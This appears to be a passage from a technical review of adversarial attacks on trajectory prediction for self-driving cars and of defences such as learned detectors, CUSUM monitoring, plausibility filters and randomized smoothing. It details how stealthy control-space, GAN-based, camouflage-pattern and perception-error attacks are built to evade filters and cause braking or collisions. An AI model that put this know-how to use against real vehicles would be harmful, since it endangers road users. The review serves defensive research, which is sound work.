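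On recordings from German roundabouts, an attack that could move the vehicle by at most 0.25 m raised Trajectron++'s average displacement error from 0.12 m to 4.99 m. Averaging over noisy positions reduced this to 1.41 m. Training the model with noise on the control states as well reduced it to 0.49 m, a far larger improvement than Zhang and colleagues achieved. In both cases the error on normal trajectories roughly tripled, to between 0.34 and 0.38 m, which is still small in absolute terms. Strong noise on the control states, applied only at run time, doubled the error under attack to 10.6 m.

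### Learned detectors

In *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a neural network could do better than Zhang and colleagues' SVM. They used Argoverse 1 and Argoverse 2, two collections of recorded city driving, with two seconds of history at ten positions a second. They followed Zhang and colleagues' method to generate random attacks, which maximise the average error in any direction, and lateral attacks, which push the forecast to the side. They kept only successful attacks, with an ADE above 5 m for random attacks or a sideways error above 1.5 m for lateral ones, so missing any of them is a serious failure.

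The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal trajectory. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The SVM on acceleration reached 0.63 for random attacks and 0.75 for lateral attacks on Argoverse 1, and 0.59 and 0.64 on Argoverse 2.

These are poor results for a detector based on acceleration, especially since the jumps from shifted positions should stand out more at the higher sampling rate. Measurement noise is a likely reason, because the higher rate amplifies it too, so the normal recordings may be nearly as jagged as the attacks. Jiao and colleagues did not test the variance threshold on these data, although it had beaten the SVM in the earlier study.

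The best learned detector uses the road map and the surrounding vehicles as well as the trajectory. A neural network trained for prediction turns each scene into 128 numbers, and a second network compresses these to 32. Contrastive learning places normal scenes close together and attacked scenes far from them. An SVM then classifies each scene from its 32 numbers. On Argoverse 1, the detector's AUC was 0.93 for random attacks and 0.98 for lateral ones. The baseline also uses an SVM, so the gain must come from the better description of the scene.

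This detector needs labelled attacks for training, but a defender may not have examples of the attack they face. Jiao and colleagues therefore trained it on lateral attacks and tested it on random ones. Its AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.89. They then built an unsupervised detector, which learns only from normal driving. It compresses each scene into ten numbers, some of which represent the vehicle's apparent intention to turn or change lanes and how closely it follows the car ahead, and reconstructs the trajectory from them. It flags the trajectory if the reconstruction is far from the input. Its AUC was 0.81 for random attacks and 0.83 for lateral ones.

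The study gives no false positive rates, but its F1 scores give a rough idea of how common false alarms were. F1 combines recall (the true positive rate) with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Jiao and colleagues computed it at a recall of 0.8, so every detector missed 20% of attacks. Precision then equals 0.8 × F1 / (1.6 − F1). For random attacks on Argoverse 1, this gives a precision of 37% for the SVM on acceleration and 82% for the contrastive detector. Both figures depend on the share of attacks in the test set, and precision would be far lower on real roads, where attacks are rare. The table also lists an F1 of 0.99 for the contrastive detector on Argoverse 2, which cannot be right as described, because the highest possible F1 at a recall of 0.8 is 0.89.

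Fan, Wang and Li presented another unsupervised detector for attacks on trajectory prediction at INDIN, an industrial informatics conference, in 2024. Schumann and colleagues single it out in their 2026 study of smoothing as a method that could keep a self-driving car from being misled, but they give no detection rates. They describe other defences as largely unexplored.

### Monitoring the forecast instead of the motion

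A detector can also ignore the vehicle's motion and watch how wrong the forecasts turn out to be. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) introduced this approach for changes in driving that stay within expected variation, which a plausibility filter would have difficulty flagging. It uses CUSUM, a classic method from statistics for spotting the moment when a stream of data changes. After each forecast error ε, the detector updates a running total S:

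S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln(g(ε) / f(ε)))

Here f is the distribution of errors in normal driving and g the distribution under attack. An error that is twice as likely under attack as in normal driving adds 0.69 to S, and one that is twice as likely in normal driving subtracts 0.69. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold, so a run of moderate errors will trigger it, though a single large error may not.

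Guo and Su (2025) refined the method in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*. They found that normal errors fall into two groups, low ones in simple traffic and high ones in complex traffic, and gave each group its own threshold. They appear to have used Zhang and colleagues' attack, since both papers list the same errors for GRIP++ on NGSIM, 7.29 m before the attack and 9.24 m after. The refined detector reached an AUC of 0.93 with GRIP++, up from 0.87 for the earlier version, and 0.95 with FQA, up from 0.89. Two simpler statistical tests scored lower with GRIP++, 0.72 for a z-score test and 0.76 for a chi-square test.

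The main results are for a defender who knows the distribution of errors under attack. Without that knowledge, the AUC fell to 0.895 and the average delay before an alarm rose from 8.2 to 12.4 time steps. At two steps a second, even the shorter delay is about four seconds. The method also can't detect a wrong forecast until the vehicle has moved. In the lane-change attack, the self-driving car would probably have braked by then. So this detector suits sustained attacks better than brief ones, and it would work best behind a plausibility filter that can act on the input immediately.

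Its false alarm rate was 0.034 per time step, which by the paper's definition means about one false alarm every 29 steps. This rate is not comparable with the share of normal trajectories that a filter flags.

### The results side by side

The studies share no common measure, but the AUC of Zhang and colleagues' variance threshold can be approximated from the one setting they published, which had a false positive rate of 27% and a true positive rate of 88%. Straight lines from that point to the two ends of the ROC curve have an area of 0.80 under them, so the AUC should be at least 0.80 if the curve is concave.

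| Detector | Attack and data | Miss rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range check at the attack's own limits | Position shifts up to 1 m, Apolloscape, 2 Hz | 100%, by construction | not measured | not measured |
| Variance threshold (Zhang and colleagues) | Position shifts up to 1 m, Apolloscape, 2 Hz | 12% | 27% | at least 0.80 (calculated) |
| SVM on acceleration (Jiao and colleagues) | Random and lateral attacks, Argoverse 1, 10 Hz | fixed at 20% | not given | 0.63 and 0.75 |
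| Contrastive detector (Jiao and colleagues) | Random and lateral attacks, Argoverse 1, 10 Hz | fixed at 20% | not given | 0.93 and 0.98 |
| Unsupervised reconstruction (Jiao and colleagues) | Random and lateral attacks, Argoverse 1, 10 Hz | fixed at 20% | not given | 0.81 and 0.83 |
| Two-threshold CUSUM on forecast errors (Guo and Su) | Physically constrained attack, three datasets | not given; delay of 8.2 steps | 0.034 per time step | 0.93 and 0.95 |

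In these results, a simple threshold on the variance of acceleration does about as well as an unsupervised neural network and clearly worse than one trained on labelled attacks. The comparison is rough because the data differ, and noise at 10 Hz could lower the threshold's score. Testing the threshold on Argoverse would settle the question with little effort.

All of the attacks in the table target the prediction model, and none of the studies describes an attacker who also optimised against its detector. Learned detectors offer no obvious protection against such an attacker, because one who can compute gradients through a prediction network can also compute them through a detection network.

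### Attacks designed to look ordinary

While detectors improved, attackers removed the unsteady acceleration that the variance threshold relies on. *SA-Attack* (2024) first searches without constraints for the trajectory shapes that most mislead the model, then builds a trajectory with continuous curvature and a smooth transition into the vehicle's future path. *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024) argues that earlier attack trajectories differ so much from human driving that anomaly detectors can easily identify them. It reports a less conspicuous attack that succeeded more than 87% of the time and caused hard braking in a simulator.

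A third attack has a detector built into its training. In *Adversarial Attack on Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Fan, Wang and Li (2024) train a network to generate attack trajectories against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell them from real driving. The generator improves until its trajectories have the statistical features of real ones, and a vehicle model then makes them drivable. The training is meant to make the distribution of attacks resemble that of normal driving, which, by the inequality for stealthy attacks, would lower the upper bound on the performance of every detector that examines only the trajectory.

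When a filter restricts attackers to small, smooth changes, the damage they can still do depends on the prediction model. In the roundabout tests, the control-space attack could shift a trajectory by at most 0.25 m. It increased Trajectron++'s average error by about twenty times that limit, but raised ADAPT's from 0.54 to 0.66 m, an increase of about half the limit. Such a filter would leave Trajectron++ vulnerable, but it might be enough to protect ADAPT on those roads.

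## Measured acceleration and curvature of attack trajectories

Measurements of attack trajectories are more widely useful than detection rates, because a designer can compare them with any proposed limit, while a detection rate describes only one filter at one setting. In 2025, Schumann and colleagues ran position-space and control-space attacks on the same recordings and published the average acceleration and curvature of each. The position-space attacks implied average accelerations of 36 to 56 m/s², several times gravity. The control-space attacks averaged 0.85 to 1.8 m/s², typical of ordinary driving, but misled the prediction model much less.

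### The recordings and the attacks

The recordings are 1,024 left turns from L-GAP, a driving-simulator dataset in which 16 people turned across the path of an oncoming self-driving car, either in front of it or behind it. The turning car is the attacker, and the oncoming car forecasts its path with Trajectron++. The model receives 1.2 s of history and predicts the next 1.2 s, at ten positions a second. Each forecast is timed for the last moment when the oncoming car could still stop before the junction, so a wrong forecast could make a collision unavoidable.

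They compared three ways of altering the left-turning car's history. The first shifts its positions with no limit on acceleration or curvature. The second also shifts positions, but within limits on speed, acceleration and jerk calculated from the data using Zhang and colleagues' method. The third is the control-space attack. All three keep the altered car within 0.9 m of its recorded path. They ran each attack with four goals: a large average error, a large final error, a forecast of a collision that will not happen, and a forecast that misses a collision that will.

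### How the control-space attack works

The attack starts from a recording of a human driver and repeats a short cycle 100 times:

1. It recovers the acceleration a(t) and curvature κ(t) at every step of the recording, both before and after the moment of the forecast. It does this only once.
2. It adds a change δa(t) to each acceleration and δκ(t) to each curvature. All the changes start at zero.
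3. It runs the vehicle model forward from the recorded starting position to get the altered path.
4. It gives the altered history to the prediction model and calculates how well the forecast serves the attacker's goal.
5. It calculates how a small adjustment to each change would affect that result, adjusts all of them in the helpful direction, and cuts back any that exceed the limits.

The fifth step needs access to the prediction model's internal parameters, because the calculation passes backwards through both the model and the vehicle equations. The limits are:

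|δa(t)| ≤ 2 m/s² and a_min ≤ a(t) + δa(t) ≤ a_max

|δκ(t)| ≤ 0.05 per metre and |κ(t) + δκ(t)| ≤ 0.2 per metre

Here a_min and a_max are the lowest and highest accelerations in the dataset. The right-hand limits are absolute and keep the trajectory drivable. The curvature limit of 0.2 per metre, for example, corresponds to a turning radius of 5 m. The left-hand limits are relative and keep the trajectory close to what the human driver did. If the driver braked at 3 m/s², the attack can change the braking to any value from 1 to 5 m/s².

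Small changes to the controls add up, so the car can drift far from the recorded path even when the controls are limited. The attack therefore includes a penalty of −ln(0.9 − d), where d is the distance in metres from that path. The penalty is 0.1 at d = 0, 2.3 at d = 0.8 and 4.6 at d = 0.89, and grows without bound as d approaches 0.9. If an adjustment would still carry the car past 0.9 m, the attack keeps halving the adjustment until the car stays within that distance.

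*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Hagenus, 2024), the master's thesis behind this work, reports a relative limit on acceleration 40 times the one on curvature, so the attack takes proportionally larger steps in acceleration. Otherwise the search would converge at very different speeds for the two.

### The measurements

The table shows the attacks that maximise ADE, followed by the hidden-collision attack. The largest shift is the furthest the attack moved the car from its recorded position during the observed 1.2 s. All values are averages over the recordings.

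| Attack | ADE | Acceleration | Curvature | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 m | 0.51 m/s² | 0.006 per metre | none |
| Positions, no motion limits | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² | 20.9 per metre | 0.77 m |
| Positions, Zhang and colleagues' limits | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² | 20.1 per metre | 0.71 m |
| Control states | 1.030 m | 1.66 m/s² | 0.006 per metre | 0.84 m |
| Control states, future path constrained too | 0.250 m | 0.90 m/s² | 0.005 per metre | 0.15 m |
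| Control states, hidden collision | 0.123 m | 0.85 m/s² | 0.006 per metre | 0.07 m |

Both position-space attacks produce motion that no car could perform. A curvature of 20 per metre is a turning radius of five centimetres. This figure is probably due partly to the curvature formula, which divides by speed, because a shifted position can make the car seem almost to stop. The accelerations are not inflated in this way. The first attack shifted each position by 0.195 m on average, and at ten positions a second, shifts of that size can add at most about 78 m/s² to the average acceleration. The measured 53 m/s² is two thirds of that, so neighbouring positions must often have been shifted in nearly opposite directions.

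Schumann and colleagues suspect that such attacks exaggerate the weakness of prediction models. Physically impossible motion is far outside a model's training data, so a large error on it is weak evidence of how well the model would predict a real car's motion.

The control-space attacks shifted the car just as far, but smoothly. With only the past constrained, the average acceleration rose by 1.15 m/s² and the average curvature did not change, so most of the shift probably came from speed. A steady extra acceleration of about 1.2 m/s² would move a car 0.84 m in 1.2 s. This is close to the measured rise, which suggests that the attack mostly changed the acceleration in one direction. Such an attack adds little to the variance of acceleration.

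### Whether the control-space attack fooled the model

An ADE of 1.03 m is nine times the normal error, but it does not show that Trajectron++ made a mistake, because the altered car had already left the recorded path. A sensible forecast would continue the altered motion. For a car that ended the history 0.84 m from its recorded position, this forecast would have an ADE of 0.84 m if the car had returned to its recorded speed, and about 1.75 m if it had kept the extra speed from a steady push. The measured ADE lies between these two values.

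When the group also constrained the future path, ADE fell to 0.250 m. This was 0.135 m above normal, an increase close to the car's largest shift of 0.15 m.

The attack designed to maximise ADE reached 0.250 m, but an attack that aimed for a large final error under the same constraints reached an ADE of 0.581 m. The first search had evidently stopped well short of the best attack. Schumann and colleagues attribute the difference to the final position, which usually has the largest error and gives the search a stronger signal. A more thorough search might find larger errors within the same limits, so these errors are lower bounds on the worst case.

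The attempts to create a false collision forecast mostly failed. Without an attack, 1.5% of the predicted paths collided with the oncoming car, and the control-space attack raised this to about 2%. In this scenario, the attack could make the forecast less accurate but seldom gave the self-driving car a new reason to brake. A left turn across traffic may be poorly suited to this goal, because an error that widens the predicted turn can take the car out of the oncoming lane.

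### Why the data-based limits failed

The second attack's average acceleration was 49.4 m/s² with Zhang and colleagues' limits, which were meant to keep it realistic, and 53.4 m/s² without them. Schumann and colleagues attribute the small difference to the dataset, L-GAP, which includes several collisions with accelerations and curvatures far outside normal driving. Because the limits are absolute values calculated from the recordings, a few extreme values widen them for every trajectory. Schumann and colleagues suggest using a quantile instead, such as a value that only a small share of normal driving exceeds, and adding relative limits like those in their own attack.

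The numbers fit this explanation. An average can't exceed the limit on the individual values, so if the group calculated acceleration the same way for the limit and the measurement, the limit must have been at least 49 m/s². Zhang and colleagues' loosest limit, from Apolloscape, was 9.9 m/s².

The sampling rate explains why the failure was so extreme. At ten positions a second, small shifts in position can imply enormous accelerations. At two positions a second, as in Apolloscape, shifts of up to 0.9 m can add at most 14.4 m/s². The same faulty limit would have allowed much smaller accelerations there, and the trajectories might have passed for hard driving.

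A range check with limits taken from this dataset by the same method would have passed the attack, even though a car can't accelerate at five times gravity. So the position-space attacks are easy to catch only if the designer bases the limits on vehicle physics or on data without crashes and tracking errors.

Sensible limits would also force a position-space attacker to spread the shift over many steps, because an acceleration limit of a few m/s² at 10 Hz would allow a single position to move by at most a centimetre or two. The result would look much like a control-space attack. The difference between the two groups in the table therefore comes more from the limits than from whether the attacker edits positions or controls.

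### Testing the claim about simple filters

Schumann and colleagues used these averages to claim that simple filters would catch position-space attacks, but they did not run such a filter. In their 2026 study of randomized smoothing, they add that their control-space attacks are not easy for such filters to detect, again without running one. The journal version of the attack study, also published in 2026, extends the attacks to a second prediction model and more datasets, but its abstract does not mention a filter test either.

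The first half of the claim is very likely right for limits based on vehicle physics. *Waymax*'s limit of 6 m/s² is about a sixth of the lowest average among the position-space attacks. But a miss rate can't be calculated from an average over 1,024 recordings. The search may have changed some recordings only slightly because they were hard to attack, and those would pass the check but do little harm.

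Whether a filter detects an attack depends on the attack and on what the filter measures. The relative limit prevents any acceleration value from being more than 2 m/s² above the recorded one, so a range check at 6 m/s² would flag an altered trajectory only if the human driver had already exceeded 4 m/s². Nearly all of the control-space attacks should therefore pass this check.

A tighter check might do better. If the recorded accelerations were normally distributed around zero, an average size of 0.51 m/s² would imply a standard deviation of 0.64 m/s², which puts a three-standard-deviation limit at 1.9 m/s². The strongest control-space attacks average up to 1.79 m/s² over the whole history, so many would probably exceed this limit at some point. Real accelerations are not normally distributed, because most drivers hold their speed for a while and then brake, and the limit would flag anyone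 who brakes firmly before a junction. But the strong attacks tripled the average acceleration, and a filter designed for this one kind of junction might have caught some of them. The claim is better supported for the attacks with a constrained future and the hidden-collision attack, whose averages are only 0.3 to 0.6 m/s² above normal.

Jerk is the largest gap in the evidence. The attack limits the change to each acceleration but not how fast that change varies, so it could add 2 m/s² at one step and subtract 2 m/s² at the next. At 10 Hz, that is an extra jerk of 40 m/s³, more than twice the loosest of Zhang and colleagues' limits. The averages suggest that the attack on ADE adds a steadier acceleration, but they can't rule out a few sharp switches, and Zhang and colleagues published neither jerk nor peak values. Even if the added acceleration is steady, a filter that keeps more than 1.2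 s of history would compute a jerk of about 12 m/s³ at the first observed position if the acceleration starts there at full strength. An attacker who knew this could increase it gradually instead.

Measurement noise helps the attacker. The group smoothed the L-GAP recordings because the measured positions were noisy, so the average of 0.51 m/s² for normal trajectories comes from cleaner data than a self-driving car's tracker would provide. If each position had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one centimetre, the errors alone would produce an average apparent acceleration of about 2 m/s² at 10 Hz, more than any control-space attack in the study. A filter on such data would have to smooth the positions first or use wider limits, and either would hide a small change in acceleration.

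The group has released its code, and a test would be simple. It would run range, jerk and variability checks on the altered and original trajectories, with and without realistic noise, and measure the miss rate and false positive rate at each threshold.

### The collision that the forecast missed

With the hidden-collision goal, 72.3% of the altered paths collided with the oncoming car, but the average displacement error (ADE) of the forecasts stayed close to the 0.115 m measured without an attack. It was 0.105 or 0.123 m, depending on how the attack measured distance from the recorded path. The model was wrong only 1.2 s before the collision, which leaves the self-driving car almost no time to respond.

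This attack is hard for a filter to detect. It moved the observed positions by at most 5 to 7 cm on average, little more than the error of a good tracker. Moving a car 7 cm in 1.2 s takes a steady extra acceleration of only 0.1 m/s², but the average acceleration rose by about 0.33 m/s², so some of the changes in acceleration must have cancelled out. If the changes averaged 0.33 m/s² in size and none exceeded the 2 m/s² limit, their variance was between 0.1 and 0.7 m²/s⁴. That is below the variance of 1 calculated earlier for a driver braking for a red light, so a variability check that accepts this driver would probably accept the attack too.

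The altered history's contribution to the collisions is less clear. One part of the attack's objective moves the future path towards a collision, and the other keeps the forecast close to the one for the unaltered history. An unaltered history satisfies the second part perfectly, so the attacker could in principle approach the junction as the human driver did and deviate only after the forecast. Within the limits, the car could then shift 1.44 m along its path in 1.2 s, or 0.9 m sideways at 5 m/s, and either might turn a narrow pass into a collision.

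The ADE figures don't settle this, because they compare the forecast with the recorded future rather than with the path that led to the collision. Schumann and colleagues did not report a version of the attack that left the history unchanged. If that version also caused collisions in around 70% of cases, the result would show the limits of forecasting rather than the effect of deceptive histories. No filter on past motion can detect something the other driver has not yet done. A planner can still guard against it by keeping enough distance for the moves a nearby car could make, not only those the model predicts.

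### Other attacks built to look normal

The idea of altering controls comes from *AdvDO*, which recovers them from each car's position, heading and speed. Schumann and colleagues took their relative limits from it. The *AdvDO* attack raised prediction error by 50% on general measures and by 37% on measures that reflect the effect on planning. These increases are far below the 167% that Zhang and colleagues reported for position-space attacks, though the two studies used different models and data. *AdvDO* penalises large shifts but, as Hagenus points out, sets no absolute limit on how far the car may stray from its original path. As a defence, Cao and colleagues trained a model on these attacks, which made it 54% more robust.

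*SA-Attack* instead repairs a position-space attack afterwards. Once it has found misleading positions, a simulated car follows them using pure pursuit, a standard method that repeatedly steers towards a point a fixed distance ahead on the path. The car cuts off the sharp corners, which keeps the curvature continuous. Hagenus considers this more realistic than limits calculated from data. The repair removes the sideways jumps before the trajectory reaches the victim, so a filter cannot use them to detect the attack. It may also remove some of the shifts that misled the model, which is the usual trade-off when making these attacks more realistic.

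Dong and colleagues, whose *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* reported a success rate above 87%, instead penalized high curvature and rapid changes in curvature during the search. At a constant speed, lateral jerk is v² times the rate of change of curvature, so a trajectory that keeps curvature and its rate of change low will tend to pass a filter's limits on lateral acceleration and lateral jerk. But because a penalty is weaker than a limit, the search can still accept a sharp turn if it misleads the model enough, and a filter might catch some of the most damaging trajectories. The penalty also doesn't restrict speeding up or braking, so a filter that checks longitudinal acceleration and jerk would be just as effective.

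These attacks normally require the victim model's internal parameters, but an attacker may be able to do without them. Schumann and colleagues note that attacks often transfer between models trained on similar data, so an attacker could prepare one on a substitute model. *DTP-Attack* (2026) needs only yes-or-no answers about whether a trajectory achieved the attacker's goal, such as making the model misjudge another driver's intention. It also omits hand-set limits on acceleration or curvature, on the grounds that such limits capture real vehicle dynamics poorly.

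A search of this type would suit an adaptive attacker, because a filter that applies a threshold to variance or to the number of times acceleration changes sign also gives a yes-or-no answer. The attacker could search for trajectories that cause a wrong forecast without raising an alarm, even without the filter's formula or gradients. This requires a copy of the filter or some way to observe its alarms. *DTP-Attack* was designed to fool prediction models, not filters, so how many attempts the combined search would take is an open question.

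### How much error a small shift causes

Realistic attacks can move a car only a little without standing out, so their danger depends on how much small shifts change the model's predictions. The 2026 smoothing study by Schumann and colleagues has the best data on this. It tested the control-space attack on two models (Trajectron++ and ADAPT) and two datasets, the simulated left turns and rounD, which contains real traffic at German roundabouts. The table shows how much ADE rose when the attack could move the car by up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m.

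| Model and recordings | Normal ADE | Rise at 0.25 m | Rise at 0.5 m | Rise at 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 m | 0.19 m | 0.37 m | 1.58 m |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 m | 0.70 m | 1.09 m | 1.78 m |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 m | 4.87 m | 5.45 m | 6.22 m |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 m | 0.12 m | 0.12 m | 0.21 m |

The rise in error divided by the permitted shift is a rough lower bound on L, the factor by which a model can magnify a change in its input. For Trajectron++, this bound is below 1 for a 0.25 m shift on the left turns and almost 20 on the roundabouts. Accuracy in normal traffic did not indicate robustness to attack. Trajectron++ on the roundabouts had the lowest normal error of the four and by far the highest error under attack.

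These differences determine how much a filter can limit an attack's effect even when it never raises an alarm. If tighter limits cut the attacker's shift from 1 m to 0.5 m, the added error for Trajectron++ on the left turns would fall by three quarters. On the roundabouts, even a cut from 1 m to 0.25 m would remove only about a fifth of the added error. A designer should therefore measure the prediction model's sensitivity before relying on a filter to contain attacks, and should work on the model itself where a very small, drivable shift causes an error of five metres.

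### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing, the averaging over noisy copies described earlier, reduces this sensitivity without having to detect anything. For a model f and an input x, the smoothed forecast is:

g(x) = (1/N) Σ f(x + εᵢ)

Each εᵢ is a fresh sample of normally distributed noise, and Schumann and colleagues used N = 20. An attack is a precise adjustment to one input. If the model makes its large error only near that trajectory, most of the noisy copies fall outside the sensitive region and the average stays close to a normal forecast. Averaging can't help if the model makes large errors on all the nearby trajectories too.

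The group matched the noise on positions and the noise on control states so that both move the car by about the same distance, but a plausibility filter would treat the resulting copies very differently. With noise of 0.25 m on each position at 10 Hz, the apparent acceleration has a standard deviation of about 61 m/s². For a history of 12 positions, the equivalent control noise under their formula is only about 1 m/s² of acceleration, so those copies still resemble driving. The group therefore expected control noise to harm normal forecasts less.

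That was true for ADAPT but not for Trajectron++. For each model, the next table uses a noise setting that improved its forecasts under attack in every test. Both settings add noise of 0.25 m only at inference, to the positions for Trajectron++ and to the control states for ADAPT.

| Model and recordings | Normal ADE, before and after smoothing | ADE under a 1 m attack, before and after smoothing |
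|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 m, 0.47 m | 2.06 m, 2.02 m |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 m, 0.34 m | 6.34 m, 2.71 m |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 m, 1.16 m | 2.95 m, 1.43 m |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 m, 0.49 m | 0.75 m, 0.57 m |

Smoothing seems to clearly help ADAPT. It halved the error under attack on the left turns and slightly improved normal forecasts on both sets of recordings. The group attributes this to noise discouraging the model from relying on incidental details of its input. For Trajectron++, the benefit on the left turns was only 2%. On the roundabouts, the error under attack fell by more than half but was still large at 2.7 m, and the normal error tripled. That increase is inconsistent with the study's conclusion that normal accuracy suffers at most marginally.

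On the roundabouts, training Trajectron++ with noise on the control states again worked much better, reducing the error under a 1 m attack to 1.10 m. For ADAPT, the same training worked slightly worse than smoothing at run time alone, both normally and under attack. Too much noise can also do more harm than the attack. With 1 m of noise on the positions, ADAPT's normal error on the left turns rose from 1.17 to 6.58 m, more than twice its error under the strongest attack without smoothing. A designer could not use these results to choose the type and amount of noise without testing the particular model on the roads where it will operate.

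Averaging can also mislead when a driver has two options. If half of the noisy copies lead to a forecast that the car will turn and half to a forecast that it will wait, averaging them position by position can produce a car that creeps into the junction, which neither forecast contained. This compromise might even score well on ADE, but a planner could respond badly to it. Passing all the forecasts to the planner as separate possibilities would avoid the problem but give the planner more work.

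Schumann and colleagues do not describe an attack optimised against the smoothed model, so an adaptive attacker might still cause some of the damage that smoothing prevents by searching for a trajectory that misleads most of the noisy copies at once. An existing theorem on smoothing gives a set that will contain the smoothed forecast with high probability for any sufficiently small attack. The group left open whether this set is small enough to be useful for driving. If it is, a planner could avoid the whole set without needing to know whether an attack was under way.

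Smoothing and a plausibility filter can work together, since the filter removes impossible jumps and smoothing weakens the small changes that pass. The filter has to run first, because adding noise to the positions before checking them would make nearly every vehicle appear to break the limits.

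## Attacks that corrupt perception or the planner's state data

The attacks measured so far suit an attacker who drives a real car along the misleading path. An attacker could instead falsify the victim's sensor or software data, and whether a plausibility filter can catch this depends on where the false data enters. A filter placed directly after tracking can check errors that start in the camera or the detector, but not data altered after it has passed through the filter. This section covers the attacks in order from the camera to the planner, and a separate section covers false radio messages.

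### A painted car that appears to cut in

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a fixed pattern for a car's bodywork. As a self-driving car approaches, its cameras view the pattern from a changing angle, and the error in the painted car's detected position grows from frame to frame. The tracker then records even a parked car as drifting towards the self-driving car's path.

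The group rendered the pattern onto nuScenes camera images from 220 scenes rather than painting a real car. They attacked three camera-only detectors and passed the results through two complete chains of tracker, prediction model and planner. In the main test, on scenes not used to design the pattern, the detected position moved by 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 m on average over three frames. The forecast moved by about 3 m, and the planner braked at 3 m/s² or more in 55% of cases with one chain and 62% with the other. Patterns designed and tested on the same scenes did better, reaching 87.5% (seven of eight scenes) at best.

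Some of this braking may be due more to the planners than to the illusion. Removing the part of the search that pushes the detected position reduced the shift in the third frame from 0.68 to 0.12 m for one detector, yet the planners still braked hard in 16% and 23% of cases.

A check on control states would probably miss the average attack. If the frames are half a second apart, as nuScenes' annotated frames are, the three average shifts add at most 0.5 m/s² of acceleration and 1 m/s³ of jerk, which are below Zhang and colleagues' sideways limits for Apolloscape of 1.9 m/s² and 3.2 m/s³. Even the strongest braking example in the study, with shifts of 0.31, 0.63 and 0.91 m, stays within both limits. Individual attacks may be rougher, because the shift grew steadily in only 71% of cases.

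The parked version has a weakness that the moving version lacks, because cars can't slide sideways. A false sideways speed of 0.46 m/s turns the apparent direction of a car driving at 10 m/s by less than 3 degrees, but it makes a parked car appear to move at 90 degrees to its heading. Since the attack keeps the detected heading close to the true one, a filter could catch this mismatch by comparing heading with direction of movement. This would work only if the drift exceeded the normal wander in a parked car's detected position, and the curvature test is least reliable at such low speeds.

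The group suggests defending against the attack by combining several sensors, checking consistency over time, and detecting adversarial patterns, but tested none of these defences. In their results, a pattern designed for one detector moved the position reported by another by at most 0.13 m in the third frame, so a car that ran two different detectors might notice that they disagreed. An attacker who knew both detectors could try to design a pattern that works on both.

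### Small detection errors that cause collisions

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) changed the detector's output directly, altering the positions and orientations of detected cars and deleting some detections. They passed the remaining detections through a simple Kalman-filter tracker to one of two planners in CARLA, a driving simulator. They searched for errors that make the planner crash the car while keeping scores on standard measures of perception quality as high as possible.

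The search first hides a car completely from the planner. If this causes a collision, the search shortens the time the car is hidden to nearly the minimum that still causes one. It then restores more of the missing detections, with small random errors in position and orientation, and keeps each change that raises the perception score without preventing the collision.

The search found collisions in all five test scenarios. In a left turn across traffic, the planner crashed after the detector missed one of 390 detections, with an average position error of 6 cm in the rest. While overtaking a stationary car, it crashed after two of 341 detections were missed, with an average error of 21 cm. Causing a crash was harder when the planner was following a car in the same lane, where the search had to delete at least 63 of 473 detections. Most of these flawed inputs scored better than a real detector,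 BEVFusion, did in 99% of the scenes where the group had measured it.

That comparison suggests a filter would struggle to distinguish attacks from ordinary errors. At ten positions a second, independent errors averaging 6 cm would produce apparent accelerations of roughly 12 m/s² in each direction, which a range check on raw detections would flag. But if BEVFusion's ordinary errors are even larger, the same check would flag nearly every car on the road. The tracker's smoothing reduces both kinds of error, so it doesn't make them easier to tell apart. The group also noticed that some attacks shifted the position errors in clusters, which gradually pulled the tracker's estimate away from the true position.

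Missing detections are even less visible. When a car disappears, the tracker extrapolates its position at constant velocity and deletes the track after a second. The calculated acceleration during the gap is therefore zero, as if the car were driving steadily. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² for half a second, its position jumps by half a metre when it reappears. A filter could flag the jump, but by then the planner has already acted on the wrong position. A filter for this fault would have to check how recently each car was detected, rather than its acceleration or steering.

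These failures depend on precise errors. When the group added random errors, the share that still caused a collision fell quickly, although perception quality stayed high. An attacker who controls detections only indirectly, through paint or a fake signal, would struggle to be that precise. The group also tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any scenario. The failure rate could still be up to about 3% per scenario, which would be far too high for a car that makes thousands of turns.

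### The latest position and the map

Attackers can also alter the prediction model's inputs. In *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024) changed one input at a time in Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, another learned prediction model, and measured how much the average displacement error (ADE) rose. In both models, changes to the most recent position and velocity raised the error far more than changes to other inputs.

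This happens largely because Trajectron++ starts its motion model from the latest position and velocity, and AgentFormer uses the latest state to convert its forecast back to map coordinates, so an error in that state passes directly into the forecast. The changes were also very large, at half of each input's range, which is 40 m for position and 15 m/s for velocity. Any range check would flag a car that jumped 40 m between frames.

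They then showed the effect on a planner in one nuScenes scene, where the self-driving car follows another vehicle. Setting the leading vehicle's latest velocity to zero made the planner stop the self-driving car from about 17.6 m/s. A filter should easily catch the altered velocity. If the leading vehicle was driving at a similar speed, then with two positions a second, the change implies braking at 35 m/s². The positions also still show a moving car, so the data would fail a check that velocity matches position. The resulting plan is equally implausible, because its next position is exactly where the car already is. The planner allows this because it limits how far the car may travel between steps but not how hard it may brake. A check on the planned trajectory, like Autoware's, should reject the plan.

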